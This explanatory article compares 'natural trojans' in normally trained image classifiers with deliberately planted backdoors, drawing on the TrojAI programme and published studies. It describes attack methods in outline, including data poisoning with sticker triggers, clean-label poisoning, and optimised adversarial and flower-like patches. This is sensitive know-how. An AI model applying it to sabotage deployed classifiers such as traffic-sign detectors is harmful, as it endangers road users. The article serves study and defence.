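# Natural trojans in image classifiers: how adversarial weaknesses act as triggers, and how they differ from planted backdoors

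## What adversarial examples and backdoors are

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A natural trojan is a small pattern, or some other fixed change, that makes the classifier assign many different pictures to the same wrong class, although nobody tampered with it. Its effect looks much like that of a planted backdoor, which somebody builds into the model on purpose.

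An organisation might buy a traffic-sign classifier from an outside supplier and find that it does well on the organisation's own test photographs. Before the model goes into a vehicle, an engineer runs a scanner, a program that searches a model for patterns with an unusually strong effect on its output. It finds a sticker-sized pattern that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The organisation now has to decide whether the model was sabotaged. The sticker is a safety problem either way, but how the organisation should respond to the supplier, and treat every other model from it, depends on how the weakness got there.

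Much of the evidence on that question comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme aims to detect backdoors in a finished AI system before anyone deploys it, according to IARPA's *TrojAI* page. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and work began in 2020. Test teams trained models with and without trojans (the programme's word for planted backdoors), and research groups submitted detectors that ran on unseen models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them with trojans. The early image models classified synthetic traffic signs, and the usual trigger was a coloured polygon, so they closely resemble the case above.

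### From pixels to class scores

To a classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, one for the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of layer *i* as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights and constants, and φ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer yields one score per class, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. If a photograph comes out at 0.90 for stop, 0.07 for speed limit and 0.03 for warning, the label is stop.

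During training, an algorithm measures the network's error on labelled examples with a cost function J, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers J. It gets that direction from the gradient, which lists how fast J would rise or fall as each weight increased.

### An adversarial example for one image

With the weights held fixed, the same gradient calculation shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the classifier more wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the network's prediction error to find changes that a person can hardly see but that still flip the label. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class.

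A cheap recipe followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true label, θ the weights and ∇ₓJ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε. On GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label the network gave a photograph. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

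Such small steps are enough because they add up. In a purely linear model, the score shifts by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. With 150,528 inputs, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01 (an invented figure), the shift is about 10.5, which is large for a class score, even though no single pixel has visibly changed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", computes the loss with that label in place of the true one and changes the pixels to lower the loss instead of raising it.

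These demonstrations are more than a decade old, but researchers still study the weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as normal for convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition for years. The important limitation in the traffic-sign case is that the gradient depends on the picture, so the attacker needs the picture first. Speckle computed for one photograph of a stop sign may have little effect when added to another.

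### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor attacker tampers with the model instead of the picture, usually by data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the training set. Gu and colleagues started from 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop-sign training images, relabeled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network as usual. The network learned to recognize ordinary signs from the clean images and learned from the doctored ones to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

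The yellow square is the trigger, one fixed pattern that sends many different inputs to a wrong class. Stop signs are the victim class, meaning the true class of the attacked inputs, and speed-limit signs are the target class.

The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tests only overall accuracy would accept it. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a buyer with an honest model for comparison might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

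A trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or it would activate the backdoor during testing and reveal it. Within that limit, the attacker can choose from many kinds of trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists stickers, faint patterns blended into the whole image, natural accessories such as glasses, and geometric warps. The attacker can also plant a backdoor without using false labels. TrojAI's *Introduction*, part of the programme's documentation, mentions changing the weights directly and using specially crafted training images with correct labels.

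Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, use adversarial examples to plant a backdoor with correctly labelled images. False labels are easy to spot. With a simple filter, they found over 20 of 100 poisoned images by checking just 300 training images. So they stamped the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. This alone hardly worked, because the network could recognise those images without the trigger. They therefore first turned each image into an adversarial example, which made its ordinary features harder to use and forced the network to rely on the trigger.

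### The stamping formula

A sticker trigger has a simple mathematical form, and most of the scanners that look for one use it:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · d

The picture x, the mask m and the pattern d all have the same size, and the formula applies to each pixel separately. Mask values range from 0 to 1. A value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and anything in between mixes the two. The table applies the formula to four grey pixels from two photographs, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

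| Pixel | Mask m | Pattern d | Photo A, before → after | Photo B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 200 → 200 | 90 → 90 |
| 2 | 1 | 250 | 180 → 250 | 30 → 250 |
| 3 | 1 | 250 | 60 → 250 | 120 → 250 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 250 | 40 → 82 | 140 → 162 |

For the fourth pixel of photo A the sum is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 250 = 82. The second pixel rises by 70 in one photograph and by 220 in the other. A stamp overwrites what was there, so the same trigger can change one picture much more than another, whereas the gradient sign method keeps every change within ε. A colour filter over the whole photograph can also act as a trigger, and TrojAI used several, but no single choice of mask and pattern in the formula describes such a filter well.

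### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a trigger by its attack success rate (ASR). Turner and colleagues define this as the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added.

Suppose the buyer has 1,000 test photographs: 400 stop signs, 250 warning signs and 350 speed-limit signs. Speed limit is the target class, so the buyer excludes those 350. If they were included, a sticker with no effect would still score close to 35%, because the model would still recognise them as speed-limit signs. The buyer then adds the sticker to the other 650 photographs. If the model classifies 360 of the stop signs and 15 of the warning signs as speed limit, the ASR is 375 / 650, or about 58%. For stop signs alone, it is 360 / 400, or 90%.

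Both figures are right. The lower one measures a universal attack, which is meant to make the model classify images from every class as the target class. The higher one measures a label-specific attack, which is meant to do this for only one victim class. TrojAI's test teams often built label-specific attacks deliberately. During training, they also put the trigger on images from other classes but kept those labels correct, so that the model would respond to the trigger only on the intended sign. An attack success rate (ASR) is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which images were counted.

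### How the two attacks compare

| | Adversarial example for one image | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | During training, or on the weights before delivery |
| Access to the model | Its gradient, or that of a similar model | Its training data, training procedure or weights |
| Access at the moment of use | The input | The input |
| Where the pattern comes from | Optimisation against a model the attacker cannot change | The attacker's free choice, which training then builds in |
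| Reuse | Usually one picture | Any picture of the victim class |

Szegedy and colleagues found that a change made to fool one network could also fool a second network trained on different data. This is why the table includes a "similar model", and why keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection.

Gu and colleagues consider backdoors different in kind from adversarial examples. They call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expect backdoors to persist even if those bugs are fixed, because networks are meant to pick out particular features and treat them specially. They also note that controlling training gives an attacker a practical advantage, since the attacker can choose an inconspicuous sticker instead of having to use whatever odd-looking one the optimisation produces against an honest network.

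Some adversarial changes can be reused across images, as a backdoor trigger can. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint change, added to a whole image, can fool a network on most natural pictures, but the attacker could not choose the resulting class. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) made that choice possible with small visible patches that an attacker can print, place in almost any scene and photograph. The classifier then outputs the chosen class and ignores the rest of the picture. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes black and white blocks that reliably made standard road sign classifiers output the attacker's chosen class. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a printed patch stays fixed once deployed, and that its effect varies with distance, viewing angle and the path of the camera.

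None of these attacks changes the training data. Reese and colleagues used TrojAI's traffic-sign models to test how closely such attacks resemble planted triggers. They optimised patches against clean and poisoned classifiers. Some patches were as small as the programme's polygon triggers and were placed on the sign in the same way. The patches acted like triggers on clean models, and their optimised content mattered, since black squares and random noise of the same size did worse. But they were less reliable than the planted triggers, which the test teams had engineered to succeed nearly every time.

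That gap does not appear in every model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched a VGG16, a standard image network, which they downloaded from the official PyTorch site and which had been trained normally on clean data. They found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, that makes the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. For comparison, they show a planted trigger from a poisoned ImageNet model that covers 4.6% of the picture. Tao and colleagues trace patterns like the VGG16 patch mainly to the make-up of the training data, and researchers disagree about whether to call them backdoors. A scanner would report the same items for this clean network as for Gu's sabotaged sign detector: a mask, a pattern, a target class and a success rate above 90%.

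## Why a classifier trained on clean data already has working triggers

One patch makes the VGG16 classify almost all ImageNet images as a single class, even though nobody added a patch to its training photographs. The reason is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A change that works on every input

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Let the score w·x be the lead of "speed limit" over "stop", so that the model answers "speed limit" whenever the score is positive. Now add ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative one:

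w·(x + ε·sign(w)) = w·x + ε·Σ|wᵢ|

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so adding the same adversarial change to any picture raises the score by the same amount. An attacker can work out this change from the weights alone. The adversarial change for one image is therefore already a trigger.

If an image has 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight size is 0.01, and each pixel changes by an ε of 0.03, the gain is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Changing 300 pixels by 1.0 each produces the same gain, 300 × 0.01 × 1.0 = 3. A small patch can therefore replace a faint change to the whole image, because the gain depends only on the total of weight times change.

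The calculation for the patch is a little optimistic, because a pixel can rise by 1.0 only if it starts black. On a mid-grey background, each pixel can change by only 0.5, so the patch needs about 600 pixels (6% of the picture) to gain 3, or fewer if the attacker places it where the weights are large.

Whether a gain of 3 is enough depends on the photograph. In a standard classifier, the lead of one class over another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a photograph gets 0.90 for stop and 0.07 for speed limit, the speed limit class starts with a lead of ln(0.07 / 0.90) ≈ −2.55. Adding 3 raises the lead to 0.45, so the label flips. A clearer photograph, with 0.99 for stop and 0.005 for speed limit, starts at about −5.3 and is still classified as a stop sign after the gain. The attack success rate on stop signs is the share of photographs that start above −3.

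### Where deep networks depart from the linear case

In a deep network, the effective weights change from picture to picture because the non-linear function φ sets negative numbers to zero, which switches off different parts of the network depending on the input. For very small changes to a picture, the network still behaves like a linear model, with weights w(x) equal to the gradient at that picture. A change computed for one stop sign can therefore have little effect on another.

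Those weights can be written as w(x) = w̄ + r(x), where w̄ is the average over many pictures and r(x) is the part peculiar to each one. If the attacker adds ε·sign(w̄) to every picture, the peculiar parts cancel on average, and the mean gain is ε·Σ|w̄ᵢ|. A universal pattern therefore works to the extent that the gradients of different pictures agree. If the shared weights average 0.001 in size, a tenth of the figure used above, the same ε of 0.03 gains 0.3 instead of 3, and the attacker has to make the change ten times as strong to get the same gain. This is one reason to expect a universal pattern to be more visible than a change made for a single picture.

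This approximation breaks down for patches. A patch moves its pixels a long way, parts of the network switch on and off as it does so, and the gradient at the original picture stops being a good guide. So attackers look for the pattern p in many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, to minimise

the average over many pictures x of ℓ(x + p, t; θ)

where ℓ is the classification loss, t the target class and θ the network's weights. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write a backdoor attack as the minimisation of this same average, except that the attacker may adjust θ as well as the pattern. With θ fixed at the values that honest training produced, what remains is the search for a natural trojan.

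Patches also benefit from the way convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. A pattern that activates a filter in one corner activates it in the others too.

### Universal patterns in real networks

The gradients of real networks agree enough to be useful to an attacker. The reasoning above doesn't guarantee this, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed it with universal perturbations, and Brown and colleagues with adversarial patches. The perturbations correspond to the faint version of the sum above, where the change to each pixel is limited. The patches correspond to the 300-pixel version, where the area is limited instead. A patch is much easier to use outside the laboratory, because ordinary variation in a physical scene can wipe out a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

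Both produce patterns that look like noise, and someone who finds a noisy square on a road sign may suspect an attack. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (revised 2022), Doan, Xue and colleagues looked for patches that resemble flowers. They trained a generative adversarial network, which produces realistic synthetic images, on unlabelled flower photographs from Google Images. Its generator turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of a flower. They pasted that flower into the lower right corner of a photograph, away from the main subject, and ran the classifier on the result. Then they used the gradient to adjust the 128 numbers, without changing the classifier's weights, and repeated the process until they had a flower that makes the classifier assign almost any photograph to the target class.

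On ImageNet, the flower triggers had reported targeted success rates of over 95%. A flower found with 100 sample images also worked across the validation set of 50,000, and moving it around the picture made little difference. Flowers found on one network transferred to other architectures trained for the same task. Without the requirement to look natural, the same method produced patches covering 2% of the image that beat earlier adversarial patches by up to 44%. The tests also covered traffic signs and face recognition.

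This weakens one of the distinctions that Gu and colleagues drew, that only an attacker who controls training can pick an inconspicuous sticker. An attacker who does not alter the model can decide that the trigger will be a flower, though the optimisation still determines which one. A harmless-looking trigger is therefore weaker evidence that somebody planted it.

### What the patterns exploit

The gradients of thousands of unrelated photographs need some reason to agree. In 2019 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the reason lies in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

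E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.5. If an allowed change to the image can lower its usefulness by at most 0.1, its worst-case value is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If an allowed change can lower it by 0.8, the worst case is −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call features of the second kind useful but non-robust, and argue that standard image datasets contain many of them. Minimizing the training loss favors features that predict the label, whether or not a person could see them.

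They also work through a case with exact answers, in which the measurements of two classes scatter normally around μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ holds the variances. If the measurements are independent, each gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Here are two invented measurements:

| | Class average | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
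| Coarse (say, overall shape) | ±1 | 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Faint (say, a fine texture) | ±0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 |

A classifier that uses either measurement alone is right 84% of the time, and one that uses both is right 92% of the time. Adding 0.4 to the faint measurement in every picture of class −1 raises the average score of those pictures from −2 to +2, and the classifier then assigns 92% of them to class +1. Adding 0.4 to the coarse measurement would raise the score by only 0.4. The trigger is not the result of a training error, since a weight of 10 on the faint measurement gives the best accuracy. A classifier that ignored the faint measurement would be immune to this trigger but would lose eight points of accuracy.

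### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For each training picture, they chose another class, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. For example, a photograph of a dog, changed slightly towards "cat", might still look exactly like a dog but have the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

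In one version they chose the new class at random, so the label was almost unrelated to what a person sees in the picture. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. The fixed rule is the harsher test, because a network that learned the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a cat and get nearly everything wrong.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on the unmodified test photographs. The last two rows relate to an objection discussed below.

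| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |
| Random labels, changes that fool only one network | – | 11.3% | – |
| Fixed rule, changes that fool only one network | – | 7.8% | – |

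Networks trained only on images that looked mislabelled still correctly classified most ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs when those labels were chosen at random, and did far better than chance even when the labels followed a fixed rule. The faint changes to the training images must therefore have carried information about the real classes. This conclusion holds even though the replication reported noticeably lower accuracy for the fixed rule.

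The same account explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from those pictures.

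### Objections and later tests

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, collected in *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'*. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) gives a direct counterexample by constructing adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier and no property of the data. The usual optimisation looks for a change that fools the network under attack, and Nakkiran adds the condition that a group of similar networks must still give the right answer. When Crawford and colleagues relabelled pictures altered in this way and trained on them, accuracy fell to around chance, as the last two rows of the table show. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point. They claim that fragile features are enough to cause the weakness, and they leave room for other causes.

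*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), another comment, concerns the random-label version. The adversarial change might add a little visible, robust information about the new class, which a network could learn from. Goh found that this accounts for a small amount of the test accuracy. The objection applies less to the fixed-rule version, because its visible features point so strongly to the wrong class.

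Ilyas and colleagues also concede that their definitions are loose enough that a "useful, non-robust feature" could be just a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. They credit this possibility to Goh, whose *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* examines what such features might look like in linear models. Such a mixture would not explain the relabelling results, though, because its fragile part predicts nothing, so a network trained on that part would fail on ordinary photographs.

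Later work has questioned how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared four ways of training a network, some of which use no labels. Features that came from attacking ordinary label-trained networks were largely useless to self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures. Robust features stayed useful throughout. The paper concludes that the fragile features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning signals that help under one style of training. On this reading, the signal is present in the data, but networks learn it because they are trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some fragile features may be less strange than they look, because they respond to small details linked to features that people recognise. Others may be artefacts of the dataset.

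Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much of the weakness comes from each source. For every adversarial example against a network, they checked how far the same change moved the predictions of four copies trained from different random starting weights. If the copies' predictions barely moved, they counted the example as a bug specific to that network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using their loosest cut-off, bugs made up 64% of the successful examples when no pixel value could change by more than 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Weak attacks therefore mostly exploit bugs, and stronger ones nearly always move features that the copies share.

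The two kinds also differ in how well they survive changes to the image. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts like those used in training, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Examples made to fool only one network went back to the correct label in 86% of cases. A trigger has to survive far more variation because it must work on entirely different pictures, so a reasonable guess is that most triggers rely on shared features. These experiments didn't test that, because they all used adversarial changes made for individual pictures.

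### In what sense training produces the weakness

Training adjusts a classifier only to lower its average error on labelled examples. If a faint texture helps to separate speed-limit signs from stop signs, the classifier learns to use it along with the shape of the sign. The useful pattern can also be easy to see, such as an object or background that often accompanies a class. Gu and colleagues' network learned its yellow square in the same way, because the square predicted "speed limit" in the doctored examples. A clean model learns its predictive pattern from unaltered photographs, and an optimiser later finds a concentrated form of it.

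The weakness is therefore a by-product of ordinary learning, though not necessarily an unavoidable one. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the dataset. The resistance depends on the strength of the attack. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on the rebuilt pictures classified 42.2% of attacked pictures correctly at an attack strength of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the originals. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that fragile features had come back, even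 though the rebuilt training set was supposed to exclude them.

### Do triggers transfer between models?

If the dataset causes natural trojans, a trigger found on some models should work on others trained on the same images. Tao and colleagues, who found 315 natural trojans in 56 normally trained models, tested this in 2022 with eight CIFAR-10 networks downloaded from one public repository. They used 100 images to build triggers that worked on a VGG-13, a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet at once, then tried those triggers on the other five networks.

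Two of the four triggers were small patches, and two changed the style of the whole picture, like a photo filter. Each pair had one universal and one label-specific trigger. Most of them exceeded 70% success on networks they had not been built on. The universal style trigger did worse on three of those networks but still flipped around half the test set, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Tao and colleagues suspect that the models learn similar low-level, spurious features from the shared dataset.

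Their follow-up tests show that the dataset is not the only factor. Triggers built on two networks from one architecture family generally worked better on networks in that family than on others. Most of those built on VGG networks were much less effective on other families, and only the patch aimed at a single victim class still worked well there. They also retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, varying one training setting at a time. Using fewer than the original 256 images per training step cut the success rates by around 20%, although the triggers still worked at least about half the time. Changing the optimiser weakened the universal patch, while changing the number of passes over the data or the learning rate made little difference.

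The design leaves several explanations open:

- All eight networks learned from CIFAR-10. Without a comparison group trained on different photographs of the same classes, the experiment cannot separate a peculiarity of this dataset from something that any collection of such photographs would contain, or from a habit common to convolutional networks.
- The optimisation kept only patterns that fooled three networks together, which favours shared weaknesses from the outset. Any one of those networks may have many other triggers that work on it alone.
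- The networks put to the test were not all strangers to the ones used for building. A ResNet-34, for example, is a close relative of the ResNet-18.

Transfer between models is good evidence that a weakness comes from shared data, but the organisation with the suspicious traffic-sign model cannot use it to rule out poisoning. If somebody had poisoned a public dataset, every network trained on it could learn the same planted trigger, and that trigger would transfer very well.

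Natural trojans also occur outside image classifiers. Tao and colleagues found them in text classifiers and in models that analyse compiled programs, and other researchers reported them in models of source code in 2023 and 2026.

### When a saboteur builds on a natural weakness

Pang and colleagues studied an attacker who combines the natural and planted approaches by slightly altering both the input and the model. A changed input may look odd, and a changed model may misclassify other pictures, which a buyer could notice. Their method adjusts the input against the current model, retrains the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of that input, and repeats.

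Experiments on four image tasks, including traffic signs and skin-cancer screening, combined changes to the input with changes to the model, using 1,000 target pictures per task. The combination worked better than the separate attacks would suggest. In the skin-lesion test, each attack was set to do a fifth of the damage it would do alone at full strength. Changing only the input then gave an average confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong class, and changing only the model gave about 0.4. Changing both gave more than 0.8.

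The trade-off between changing the input and harming results on other pictures is also lopsided. On traffic signs, an attacker who made just 5% of the input change that a pure adversarial attack needs could avoid almost half of the harm to other pictures that pure poisoning causes. The absolute benefit is small, because pure poisoning lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.27 points, but a buyer is most likely to check accuracy on other pictures.

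A geometric argument explains the direction of the effect. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and the target picture lies a distance h away on the correct side. A poisoner has to make the boundary bulge far enough to enclose the picture, and every other picture inside the bulge changes class too. If the attacker first moves the picture a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the bulge need only be (1 − z)h high. The volume of a shallow bulge in d dimensions grows roughly as its height to the power (d + 1)/2. With d = 100 and z = 0.05, the volume shrinks to 0.95^50.5, or about 7%, of what it was. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, for which the formula predicts a far bigger benefit than Pang and colleagues measured, so it only roughly explains why small changes to the input help so much.

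Most of these measurements concern individual target pictures, not one trigger that works on many, but Pang and colleagues argue that the same approach can make backdoor triggers smaller or more transparent. An attacker could start with a pattern that a model trained on clean data already responds to, then strengthen that response with a small amount of poisoning. The resulting trigger would combine a natural weakness with a planted one.

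## What intent decides, and whether it leaves a trace in the model

Whether a trigger that is partly natural and partly planted counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. One definition in the literature is based only on how the model behaves, and another on how the model came to behave that way.

### Behaviour or origin

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by behaviour. Let f be the model and g the trigger, written as a function that turns a picture into an altered picture. The model has a backdoor vulnerability if four conditions hold:

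- f classifies ordinary pictures accurately.
- Once g has altered a picture from the victim class, f assigns it to the target class.
- The same g works on most pictures of that class.
- A person would give the altered picture the same class as the original.

A single inequality covers both the trigger's success and its reuse:

average over victim pictures x of ℓ(f(g(x)), t) ≤ τ

where τ is a small threshold, and ℓ and t are the loss and the target class as before. The condition about human judgement has the same form, with a "human function" in place of f. Nobody can compute such a function, so in practice Tao and colleagues limit the distance between the original and the altered picture instead. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels. For a photo filter, it is the change in certain style statistics. Each new way of measuring distance makes room for new triggers. When they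 measured it in the frequencies that make up a picture, they found patterns like raindrops or ripples that sent 89.40% of inputs to one class, averaged over 20 models. They had predicted this kind of trigger from the definition instead of copying it from a known attack.

A backdoor is a vulnerability regardless of its origin. Tao and colleagues compare it to a flaw in ordinary software, which is a vulnerability whether a programmer added it deliberately or by mistake.

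In its final report, the TrojAI programme names weaknesses according to their origin. It prefers "natural vulnerability" for a weakness in a clean model because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. However, the executive summary still uses the term "Natural Trojans".

The buyer of the traffic-sign model needs the definition based on behaviour to judge whether the vehicle is safe, and the one based on origin to decide what to do about the supplier. Researchers also use origin to score detectors, so the choice of definition can change whether a detection counts as correct. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round, or about 220, have natural triggers that are hard to tell from planted ones. If a scanner flagged all 220, every detection would be correct by Tao's definition and a false alarm by TrojAI's.

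### Planting, knowing and using

TrojAI's reasoning contrasts a manipulated model with a brittle one that no adversary has exploited, which leaves out a clean model that someone exploits. It helps to ask separately whether anyone planted the trigger, whether anyone knows of it, and whether anyone uses it.

| Situation | Planted? | Known? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural trigger that nobody has looked for | No | No | No |
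| A researcher finds a natural trigger and reports it | No | Yes | No |
| An attacker sticks an optimised flower on a road sign | No | To the attacker | Yes |
| A supplier ships a poisoned model and waits | Yes | To the supplier | No |
| A supplier unwittingly trains on a dataset that a stranger poisoned | Yes | To the stranger | No |

Using a natural trigger is a deliberate attack, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", although nobody altered the training set. On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to pictures of other things makes models more likely to label them "deer". Someone who pastes in antlers to cause an error intends that error as much as a saboteur would, but acts only on the input.

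If investigators find stickers that fool the classifier on real stop signs, somebody probably knows of the trigger and is using it. But this does not show that the supplier planted the trigger, because anyone with a copy of the model could have found it by optimisation.

The tennis ball is also a borderline case for the behavioural definition, because a person who sees a dog with a tennis ball might accept either label. When the trigger is an object of the target class, it isn't obvious that the model has made a mistake.

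### Blame and danger

Liu and colleagues argue that whether people should use a model depends on whether its weakness arose naturally or was planted. In a clean ImageNet model, they found a 25 × 25 pixel patch, resembling a junco's eyes and beak, that made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. Any model that separates the two birds may have such a weakness, so they blame neither the model nor its makers. They say people can still use the model with discretion if they have some way of tolerating its errors, but that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, which they consider malicious.

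Tao and colleagues focus on the danger, arguing that attackers can exploit planted and natural triggers equally and that natural ones are often smaller and so harder to notice. They therefore want developers to consider adding a hardening step to normal training. All six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on this later paper, so the difference probably comes more from studying different questions than from disagreement.

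Calling natural and planted triggers equally dangerous assumes that the attacker has the model. Tao and colleagues assume the attacker has the clean model and a few sample images, but someone who planted a trigger needs neither during the attack. A planted trigger is therefore more dangerous if the owner keeps the weights secret. Whoever planted it may also have planted others, so rejecting the model can make sense even if this trigger is no stronger than a natural one.

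Liu and colleagues call natural triggers inevitable, which is too generous to makers. They attribute a trigger between two dissimilar classes to a dataset that contains too much of some feature, and better data can reduce that excess. They also suggest that anyone who publishes a pre-trained model should release figures on how similar its classes are, to warn users where natural triggers are likely. A maker who withheld such figures could be criticized even though nobody planted a trigger.

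### Triggers the attacker never chose

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that poisoning a classifier creates other triggers besides the one the attacker picked. They worked as an outsider would, with access to the poisoned classifier but not to its trigger or training data.

They first made the classifier less sensitive to fine noise by putting a denoiser in front of it and combining its predictions over many noisy copies of each picture. Strong adversarial examples against this smoothed version often contained patches of vivid colour, mostly related to the colours of the hidden trigger. A person then cropped such a patch, or copied its colour, and pasted it onto other pictures. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes.

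| Poisoning method | Classes | Attacker's own trigger | Best substitute | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 20.39% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 14.32% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 8.23% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 18.02% |

The comparison slightly favors the substitutes, because it sets the best of several handmade triggers against a single original, on test sets of only 50 or 200 images. But the method also worked on TrojAI classifiers whose exact triggers Sun and colleagues did not know. They sampled 20 poisoned classifiers from each of four rounds, and the average success rate ranged from 98.76% in the easiest round to 82.20% in the hardest.

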